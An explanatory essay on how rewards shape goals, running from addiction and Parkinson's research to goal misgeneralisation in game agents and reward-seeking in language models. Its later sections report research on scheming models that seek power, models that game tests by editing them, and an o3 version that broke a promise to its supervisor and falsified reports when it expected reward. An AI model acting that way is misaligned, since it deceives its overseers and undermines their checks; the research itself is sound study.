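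In 2004 A. David Redish proposed an explanation of addiction based on temporal-difference learning. Many drugs raise dopamine directly, so he suggested that they produce a prediction error that learning can never cancel, as electrical stimulation of a rat's brain might. The drug's stored value would then rise with every dose. If so, a light added to a tone that already predicts cocaine should still gain value. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that rats learned little about the added cue, an effect called blocking that also occurs with food.

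The simplest version of the theory is therefore probably wrong, although drugs do have an unusually strong effect. Heinz and colleagues note that in animals, drugs release considerably more dopamine than food or sex, and that this response, unlike the response to natural rewards, doesn't fade quickly with repetition. Researchers disagree about how this affects a person's motives.

### From choice to habit

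Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins argued in 2005 that people first take a drug for its effects, then from habit, and finally from compulsion, as control passes from the ventral to the dorsal striatum. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that Agustin Zapata and colleagues published in 2010. Rats pressed one lever to gain access to a second, which delivered cocaine until the experimenters disconnected it. Rats with little experience then pressed the first lever less, but rats with long experience kept pressing it, which met the usual test for a habit. When the experimenters inactivated the dorsolateral striatum, the experienced rats also pressed less.

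The human evidence is mixed. Heinz and colleagues describe one study in which people with alcohol dependence adjusted less well than healthy people when an outcome lost value, and another that found no significant difference. Tests of model-based planning have also found no significant impairment in people with alcohol use disorders, although those who planned less had more trouble cutting down. The evidence is more consistent for reversal learning, in which the better of two choices becomes the worse one. People with alcohol use disorders adapt less well to the change, even when their memory and attention are normal. This suggests that they find it harder to replace an established response, but not that their drinking is automatic.

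The step from habit to compulsion is more doubtful. In animal experiments, "compulsive" usually means that an animal keeps taking a drug even though each dose brings an immediate shock. Heinz and colleagues object that people get the pleasure at once but most of the harm much later. An agent that discounts the future can keep taking a drug despite later harm and still be sensitive to punishment. Suppose a drink has a value of 1 now and causes harm of 10 in 30 days, with a discount factor of 0.9 a day. The harm counts for only 0.42 today, so the agent drinks. If the same harm came immediately, the agent would abstain.

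### Wanting more without liking more

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use sensitises the dopamine system, so that the drug and its cues trigger increasingly strong wanting while the pleasure stays the same or declines. Wyvell and Berridge supported this in 2001 by showing that rats previously given repeated doses of amphetamine pressed a lever for sugar more than other rats did when a sugar cue appeared, even with no amphetamine in their bodies. Isabelle Boileau and colleagues reported in 2006 that a few doses of amphetamine strengthened the dopamine response to the drug in ten healthy men, and that the response was still stronger a year later.

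Incentive sensitisation can explain why drug users often say that the drug no longer gives them much pleasure. It also explains their flexibility in obtaining the drug better than habit does, because a person who feels drawn to a drug can use any available means to get it. In several studies that Heinz and colleagues review, people whose brains responded more strongly to pictures of alcohol were more likely to relapse. The stronger response seems to develop with drinking, since researchers did not find it in people before they developed alcohol use disorder.

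Brain scans of patients who have recently stopped drinking are harder to reconcile with the theory. They tend to show fewer available dopamine receptors and less dopamine production and release than scans of healthy people, and the patients with the greatest reductions often report the most craving. Heinz and colleagues suggest that the weakened system responds poorly to ordinary rewards but can still respond strongly to alcohol, so alcohol becomes more attractive partly because other things become less so. Dopamine could increase and decrease at different times or in different people, but a theory that accepts either change as the cause of craving is difficult to test.

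Alcohol cues also affect people differently. In one experiment, detoxified patients did an unrelated task with pictures of alcoholic drinks in the background. Those who stayed abstinent over the following months had reduced their approach responses when the pictures appeared, while those who relapsed had not. The successful patients seem to have treated the pictures as warnings. The effect of a cue therefore depends on how the person interprets it as well as on what it has predicted.

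### Choosing the drug in distress

Lee Hogarth argued in 2020 that most human addiction is goal-directed, meaning that people take the drug because they expect it to help, and value it most when they feel bad. He points to findings that more dependent people value the drug more highly in choice tasks, and that putting people in a bad mood makes them choose it more often, especially if they normally use it to cope. He also argues that some apparent habits in drug users arise because they pay less attention to laboratory tasks and so don't learn which action earns which reward.

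Hogarth's account fits the evidence that people with alcohol use disorders can usually still plan. It also fits what Heinz and colleagues report, that violence early in life more than doubles the risk of problem drinking, and they suggest that some victims drink deliberately to forget for a while. A smoker who sincerely wants to quit on Sunday morning but smokes on Monday night need not be acting from habit, because by then she may value relief more than abstinence.

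But a bad mood doesn't explain why a particular street or the sound of glasses should set off a craving. Heinz and colleagues object to treating addiction only as choice, because this ignores biases that people don't intend and may resist. One of their patients described sitting alone at night in front of the television, with a mailbox full of bills, when a beer advertisement came on. The patient got up and walked to a petrol station to buy liquor. The familiar evening routine could have triggered a habit, the advertisement could have aroused a craving, and the loneliness and debts could have made relief seem worth the walk. We can't tell these explanations apart from a single episode, and all three processes may have contributed.

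Heinz and colleagues take roughly this position in their 2026 review. They think drug use can be habitual in some situations even if a person's general ability to plan is intact, and that habit and choice differ in degree. They doubt that "compulsive" is the right word. They also warn that effects in this field are generally small and tend to shrink when researchers repeat a study. Treatment results give dopamine theories only limited support, since neither stimulating nor blocking one main type of dopamine receptor has reduced relapse in alcohol dependence.

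### Wants that a medicine creates

Most people with an addiction have had thousands of experiences with the drug, so it is hard to separate changes in the learning signal from what they have learned. Parkinson's disease provides a better comparison. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors, to help them move. Some then start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex so much that it damages their lives, often with no history of such problems.

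Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease in the United States and Canada and found that 13.6 per cent had at least one of four problems: compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or binge eating.

| Problem | Share of all patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive shopping | 5.7 per cent |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 5.0 per cent |
| Binge eating | 4.3 per cent |
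| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5 per cent |

Among patients with Parkinson's disease, 17.1 per cent of those who took a dopamine agonist had an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of those who did not. These figures describe one point in time, and the risk adds up over years of treatment. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients and estimated that about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop such a disorder within five years, compared with 12 per cent of those who never had.

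Doctors did not assign the drugs at random in either study, so patients who took agonists may have differed in other ways. But other evidence also suggests that the drugs are responsible. Newly diagnosed patients who have not yet taken any medication do not have these problems more often than healthy people. Some patients who take agonists for restless legs, a different condition, also develop the problems. In the study by Corvol and colleagues, the problems gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the agonist.

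A slot machine pays out no more after a patient starts treatment than it did before, so her new desire to gamble comes from a change in how her brain processes rewards and their cues, not from a better experience of gambling. In 2006, Andrew Evans and colleagues found a similar separation between wanting and liking in a small study of patients who took far more of their dopamine medicine than they needed. The medicine caused an unusually large release of dopamine in their ventral striatum, and the size of the release was related to how much they wanted the medicine but not to how much they liked it.

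Reinforcement learning suggests one way an agonist could produce such a want. Because the drug constantly stimulates dopamine receptors, it may hide the dip in dopamine firing that follows a missing reward, so the patient learns less from losses. Suppose a bet wins 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 2. A learner that gives equal weight to positive and negative errors settles on a value of −0.8 and stops betting. If the drug cuts learning from negative errors to a third of its normal rate, the value settles at +1, and the bet looks worth making. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that Parkinson's patients learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones when they were on medication, and the reverse when they were off it.

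The other possibility is that the drug directly strengthens the pull of cues, as a larger κ would in the formula for incentive salience. The patient's estimate of the odds could then be accurate. When treatment stops, a distorted value should last until the patient has gambled enough to correct it, whereas an amplified pull should weaken as the drug wears off, even if she never gambles again. A gradual recovery doesn't show which explanation is right, because doctors usually reduce the dose slowly and patients may gamble in the meantime.

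The medicine seems to strengthen wants that a patient's history and biology have already made possible, and there is little sign that it can make just anything desirable. Most patients have no such problem at any one time, and Weintraub and colleagues found that the problems were more common among younger patients and those with a family history of gambling problems. Patients' new wants are also for things that many people already find attractive.

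It is also uncertain how far these cases apply to ordinary desire. They show that a person can come to want something much more without it becoming any better, which is strong evidence against the view that people want things in proportion to the pleasure they get. But even if a change in dopamine can disturb desire, ordinary desire may not consist of what changed, just as alcohol can disturb speech although speech doesn't consist of anything that alcohol changes. Ordinary wishes also depend on reasons that a person can give and reconsider. Some patients say that the urge to gamble is not really theirs, which raises the philosophical question of whether a compulsion is a genuine desire.

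The gambling resembles a means that has become an end, since patients continue even as they lose the money that might have been their reason for gambling. But gambling is also exciting, and the drug may have made that excitement more attractive from the start. To show that a means had become an end, researchers would need evidence that a patient first gambled only for money and later wanted to gamble whether or not she could win any.

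## Experiments on agents trained in games and mazes

Artificial agents are useful for studying how the rewards a learner received relate to what it ends up pursuing. Researchers can record every reward an agent ever receives, which they cannot do for a gambler or a laboratory rat. They also choose the rewards, can repeat the same training with different ones, and can examine the agent's internal workings afterwards.

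### Which rewards should evolution build in?

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which rewards an animal should be born with. Their simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. Eating ends the animal's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness, the score that stands in for reproductive success. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

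The animal doesn't learn from its fitness. It learns from a separate reward that depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. In place of evolution, the researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to the four possible conditions and measured the average fitness that each produced over many lives, with food and water in different corners. This was the best:

| Condition | Reward per step |
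|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The animal is nearly always hungry, and while it is, thirst lowers its reward by a further 0.04 a step. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps on average, so it adds about 0.4 to the animal's total reward even if the animal eats nothing in that time. A meal raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5 for one step, a gain of 0.51. The animal therefore learns something about the value of water as soon as it drinks. If its reward depended on hunger alone, it would have to drink, find the food and eat before it could begin to learn that value. It could learn it eventually, but many of the rewards that penalised thirst produced higher fitness throughout the animal's life.

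Fitness depended on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the animal free of thirst far more of the time but left it too little time to eat.

Human thirst is similar. It is unpleasant in itself, and people don't have to discover that drinking helps them survive, though they do have to learn where to find water. Because water was useful in every simulated world, its usefulness could become part of the built-in reward, but its location varied, so each animal had to learn it. Relieving thirst was a primary reinforcer for the animal from the start, even though it was only a means to fitness.

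In another experiment, the food was in two boxes, and the animal had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions reduced the penalty for hunger while one box was half open, so the animals spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared.

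Box-opening had never depended on food in these animals' own experience, though someone who first saw them halfway through their lives might think it had outlived its purpose, like the banker's longing for the sea. Some of Allport's examples may have a similar explanation. The good workman's care, for instance, might rest partly on an innate reward for mastering things, in which case it did not start as a means and become an end.

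Later simulations have made the process less artificial. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), agents inherit their reward function from a parent, and their age and energy determine whether they reproduce or die. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), an agent's learning can change its reward function during its life, and the agents gave up a behaviour that at first brought reward but harmed them. Standard algorithms lack a process that turns what an agent has learned into new rewards. This simulation shows that a designer can add one, but not that brains have one.

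### Why reward need not become the goal

Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that the goals an agent acquires within a single lifetime can similarly differ from the reward it learns from. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Turner claims that training with reward does not, in general, produce such agents.

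The argument rests on how policy-gradient learning works. Take a game in which the agent starts on the left and a coin at the right-hand end gives a reward of 10. The agent moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where

z = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃

Each x is something the network can detect, and each θ is its weight. x₁ is 1 when there is open ground to the right. x₂ is 1 if the coin is in view on the right, −1 if it is on the left and 0 if it is out of view. x₃ would be 1 if the network represented that a reward was coming, but this network never does, so x₃ is always 0. The weights all start at 0.

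Suppose the agent happens to move right ten times in a row, sees the coin only on the last two steps, and reaches it. With a learning rate of 0.02, REINFORCE adds 0.02 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.1 to a weight for every step on which its x was 1. θ₁ rises to 1, θ₂ to 0.2, and θ₃ stays at 0, so the agent has mostly learned to move right, although all of its reward came from the coin. If the designer now puts the coin in view on the left, z is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the agent moves away from the coin with a probability of 0.69.

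In the same example, reward could have become the goal if the network had represented a coming reward at every step, because θ₃ would then have grown as fast as θ₁. Turner makes the same point with a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste is rewarding, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would strengthen that thought too. Turner concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza alone over pizza that gave them no pleasure.

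Real networks build new detectors as they learn, so we can't conclude from the update rule alone that θ₃ will stay at 0. Turner first wrote in the essay that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but later withdrew this as not true in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

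Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not be pursuing reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded only at a goal that is also the only red object in the maze, then agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward.

Quintin Pope and Turner extended these ideas to people in shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward system and so strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. According to the theory, a person's values are a collection of shards.

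*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, describes a simple shard, close to a habit, that makes a baby reach for any red disc after having had a few red lollipops. Larger shards can predict and plan, and act more like desires. The theory therefore treats habit and desire as differing in degree, whereas devaluation experiments test for two different kinds of control.

### The agent that ran past the coin

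The game in the worked example is a simplified version of CoinRun, in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

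An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to reach the wall rather than to run right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates value, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and removing the coin from the image hardly changed its estimates. The agent as a whole had therefore not acquired a single goal, since the actor had learned to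 go right while the critic had learned to value the wall.

Whether running right counts as a goal depends on the definition. Langosco and colleagues compare how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be under an arbitrary fixed rule. In their small-grid test, a policy that always walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a policy that found the real goal. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck from a new starting point scored only 0.07. By this standard, an agent that finds its way to the right through unfamiliar levels is doing more than repeating a fixed sequence of movements. But the measure doesn't test whether the agent's behaviour depends on what the outcome is worth.

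Another of their experiments is closer to a case of a means becoming an end. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen. The chimpanzee Moos adjusted better to having enough, since he lifted the handle far less when he already had 30 chips.

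Unlike the agent that stayed on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent was never rewarded for an intermediate step. It learned to collect keys from the rewards for chests alone. But it wasn't learning during the test, so the experiment doesn't show that it would keep collecting useless keys after further experience.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these agents in about 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. The researchers could predict whether it would with 82 per cent accuracy, using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the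 fork. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. Its behaviour looks like the result of two motives, one of which becomes active when cheese is near, as shard theory would predict.

The researchers then looked for the cheese motive inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer, each a small map of the maze, were active where the cheese was. Replacing these maps with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to make the agent walk to a chosen spot and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked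 better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

These edits give causal evidence that observing the agent's behaviour can't provide. But they seem to change where the network registers cheese more than how strongly it pursues cheese. If we changed a rat's memory of where its food was, it would also walk to the wrong place, and we wouldn't conclude that its desires had changed. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. This made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but they found that it was often equivalent to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese there. Adding the same difference did not make the agent seek cheese more.

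### Training the intended goal

More varied training largely prevents the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when only 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But designers have to know which accidental clue to make unreliable, and in a complicated task they may not know.

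*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the reward it got and the most it could have got. Suppose one level in 1,000 has a misplaced coin worth 10, and the agent misses it. Its average reward falls by only 0.01, which training might never correct, but its regret on that level is 10. The paper proves that an agent can misgeneralise when it approximately maximises average reward but not when it approximately minimises its worst regret. In experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict what an agent will pursue after training on two different goals in sequence.

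### Objections from human desire

None of these experiments shows that shard theory is right about how human values form. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might acquire motives, accepts much of the theory's starting point. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says that people acquire their goals and preferences by reinforcement learning during their lives. But he thinks the results depend on specific innate drives, including drives for sympathy and for other people's approval.

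If only the sight of a friend's smile were rewarding, the value of thinking about the happiness of a friend in another country should fade, as a tone's value fades when food no longer follows it. Byrnes proposes that the brain's reward system also responds to the *belief* that a friend is happy or suffering. Pope and Turner doubt that genes can specify such rewards, because a brain has to learn concepts such as "friend" and "death", and genes can't encode in advance where it will store them. Byrnes answers that the reward system does some learning of its own and can generalise from a friend's face to the thought of the friend. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, rewards could attach to things a person has learned to think about.

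Byrnes also addresses the evidence that personality depends considerably on genes and rather little on how parents raise their children. This evidence can fit with the idea that people learn what they want, because genes can affect how strongly each innate reward counts. Two children in the same home could therefore learn different wants.

Reflection is a more serious difficulty for shard theory. De Font Reaulx gives the example of a person who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less. The person has received no reward, so REINFORCE would have nothing to learn from. Shard theorists can reply that another shard, concerned with health, predicts the result of eating the donut and opposes eating it. They explain in the same way why most people avoid heroin, and why someone might turn down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish. The explanation is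 plausible, but it relies mainly on people's ability to make such predictions, which the theory's account of reinforcement doesn't explain.

The overview of shard theory describes a related gap in the theory. People get better with age at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward or punishment. Innate reward circuits would not have access to this understanding. The overview says such problems might well falsify the theory.

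Some desires don't correspond to any obvious reward. People fear death, which they have never experienced, and hope that their children will do well after they are gone. These wants may have grown out of rewards for related things, such as escaping danger or seeing a child smile. But almost any desire resembles something rewarding, so this explanation is weak unless the theory can predict which rewards will lead to which wants. Shard theorists aim to make such predictions, and so far they have come closer to doing so for agents in mazes than for people.

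### Devaluing an artificial agent's reward

Researchers have tried outcome devaluation on artificial agents, but mainly on agents they designed as models of animal habits. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated agents learned to leave by the left exit, and the experimenters then moved the goal to the right exit. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training changed their behaviour at once, while those with more training acted more habitually. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* reports similar simulations, in which the experimenters changed the value of the food from 1 to −1 after 1 to 40 sessions of training. These results show that agents designed to model habits can reproduce them.

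There appears to be no published test of this kind on the CoinRun or maze agents. For a plain policy network, the result can be predicted without running the test. Its input would not indicate that the coin had lost its value, so the network would count as habitual even though it can navigate levels it was not trained on.

Experimenters can tell an agent based on a language model that an outcome has lost its value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes what a devaluation experiment on such an agent would require. The agent would first need to have learned from the consequences of its actions. If it kept taking the action after the outcome lost its value, the experimenters would have to determine whether it had a poor record of which action earned which outcome or too strong a link between the cue and the response. The paper also warns that an agent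 can solve a simple task in many ways, so humanlike behavior in the test would not show that the agent had the same mechanism as a person.

### From small agents to agents that plan

The CoinRun agent is good evidence that an agent can learn from a reward without coming to pursue the reward or the thing that earned it. It is much weaker evidence that more capable agents won't pursue reward, because its network started with random weights and its only input was images of a game. The agent therefore had no knowledge of its training and hardly any opportunity to form the idea of a reward.

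A model-based agent may choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, in which case reward is its target by design. If the agent sets its own targets, what it will pursue is less certain. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents with a component that evaluates proposed targets and can reject mistaken ones, which reduces goal misgeneralisation. Such a component could catch an error that the CoinRun agent could not notice, but only if its evaluations are accurate in new situations.

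An agent that can reason may also discover that doing the task as intended doesn't always earn the most reward. If human raters make small, predictable mistakes, an agent can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what they will like, and training will favour that reasoning. Someone who agrees with Turner could reply that an agent which already cares about the task might avoid situations that would change its goals, as people avoid addictive drugs. But the agent would have to understand its own training and be able to choose what it experiences, and none of the agents in these games could do either.

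Turner's essay leaves open what happens when reward training starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Such a model can represent rewards, graders and tests before it receives its first reward. In the worked example, x₃ could then be 1 from the first step, and the rule that trained the small agent to run right would also strengthen reward-seeking.

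## Experiments on language models trained with reward

Unlike the agent that ran past the coin, a language model has learned a great deal before it receives any reward. Its developers first train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. That text includes many descriptions of people who cheat in exams, work for bonuses or train dogs with treats. The developers then set the model tasks, have a grader score its answers, and adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests or a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

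Animals such as rats have innate rewards, and they learn about their surroundings while hungry, thirsty or afraid. A language model has no such needs while it learns from text, and its developers add rewards later. If a trained model then acts as though it wants something, it may have learned to do so from reward, or it may be copying the people who wrote the text.

Developers also normally stop changing the network's weights once training is over. The woman with the phone formed her habit by using the phone, but giving the same answer a million times doesn't make a chatbot more likely to give it again. The chatbot can adapt within a conversation because its input includes everything written so far, but it loses this adaptation when the conversation ends, unless someone has saved the text.

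### Three kinds of motive that training might favour

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat training as selection among the many computations that influence a network's actions. Reward strengthens the computations that led to high scores. They call a computation a motivation if it favours whichever actions are predicted to bring about some result. After training, they expect the network to have motivations that led to actions which caused those same motivations to be strengthened.

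Suppose developers give a coding model one point for each of ten tests that its program passes, but one test contains a mistake. Correct code scores 9, while code written to pass every test, including the faulty one, scores 10. Training therefore favours the motive to score highly over the motive the developers intended, which was to write correct code.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could lead a model to get the highest possible score. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to it. A schemer wants something else, such as long-term power, and pursues reward because developers are likely to alter a model that scores badly. A model could also have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the user when it chats. This patchwork resembles the context-dependent influences in shard theory.

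These models would behave alike in training but could differ later. A schemer would probably try to gain power when it had a good chance, while a reward-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency. A model that wants to keep its influence refuses so that it doesn't give itself away.

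The main argument against a patchwork of narrow motives is that it works badly on unfamiliar tasks, where those motives may not apply. A general motive such as seeking reward applies everywhere, so each new kind of task should strengthen it. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, a few narrow motives may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect training to fully produce the highest-scoring motives. Many models never try certain tricks during training that would have earned more reward, so those tricks aren't reinforced, and the models' behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text.

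They also suggest how a means could become an end. During training, a schemer may never do anything except earn reward. Its original aim would then go unused and may fade, leaving a reward-seeker, partly because a network that simply pursues reward is less complicated than one that pursues it for a further reason. Allport's banker still longed for the sea after it had served its purpose, whereas this model would still pursue reward after losing the purpose itself. Nobody has yet observed such a change, and the learning rule only partly supports it. A policy gradient changes the weights that affected the rewarded actions, so an unused aim might also survive.

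Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation can fit any behaviour. By their definition, a program that always closes its brackets has a motivation to close them. The definition therefore covers both habits and desires, and telling the two apart requires an experiment that changes what the model predicts its actions will achieve.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

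A model that tries to satisfy its users and a model that tries to satisfy its grader will write the same program whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. As in outcome devaluation, they changed what the model expected an action to lead to, then tested it without letting it practice the action first.

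When a prompt states the grader's preference, capable models often recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected a grader to reward that choice. Instead of stating the preference in the prompt, the researchers therefore trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false statement as common knowledge. These documents describe what a grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so a model can't learn the behaviour by imitating them.

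A single false belief would still give ambiguous results. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions.

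The final method sets the grader against another party:

1. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer loops.
2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

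Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, G is the grader, D is the opposing party, and R is the share of answers that have the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 per cent of its answers and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be 0 if neither party affected the model's answers, and negative if the model followed users over the grader.

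A feature that is already very common has little room to increase, so changes in its percentage are misleading. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each share p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 84.

### More training, more attention to the grader

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, a reasoning model, which OpenAI had saved at different stages of reward training. The training aimed only to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The opposing parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and the features were three matters of programming style with no right answer. Covering every pairing and both directions required 36 altered copies of each version.

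On average across 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users against the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but the results were mixed on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

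They then replaced programming style with honesty. In the new documents, either the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
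|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version noted that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless it finished the program, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. A second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators, gave similar results.

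The late version's dishonesty was goal-directed by the standard of outcome devaluation, because it largely stopped when the model no longer expected a reward for it. Its honesty depended just as much on the reward it expected. The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that graders reward finishing as it had before reading any of the documents, possibly because it had already been acting as though its graders wanted finished work.

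The results for o3 mean little unless the gap measures which party a model serves. Højmark and colleagues first checked this on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each of which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect this copy had learned its role badly, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

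They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reward until they cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests. The average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly. The documents never mentioned the tricks that these models used, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit a test file.

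The evidence for o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. A small gap is hard to interpret, because a model can learn a false belief and then fail to recall it when it matters. The extra documents may also change a model in unintended ways. But every version of o3 was given the same documents, so differences in how convincing they are can't easily explain why the gap grew.

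The test also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid being altered. Both would follow the grader and show the same gap. Mallen and Shlegeris's test might separate them, because it offers the model reward in exchange for giving up influence. The grader gap is therefore good evidence that reward training can make a model pursue reward, but it leaves open whether the model has come to pursue reward for its own sake or still does so only as a means.

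### A direction for things going well or badly

Reward might also change a model in ways that don't depend on beliefs about a grader. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) looked for such changes by training language models on a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and receipts marked the ordinary path. In Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, the ruler was worth +20 points, the card index −10 and a receipt −0.1.

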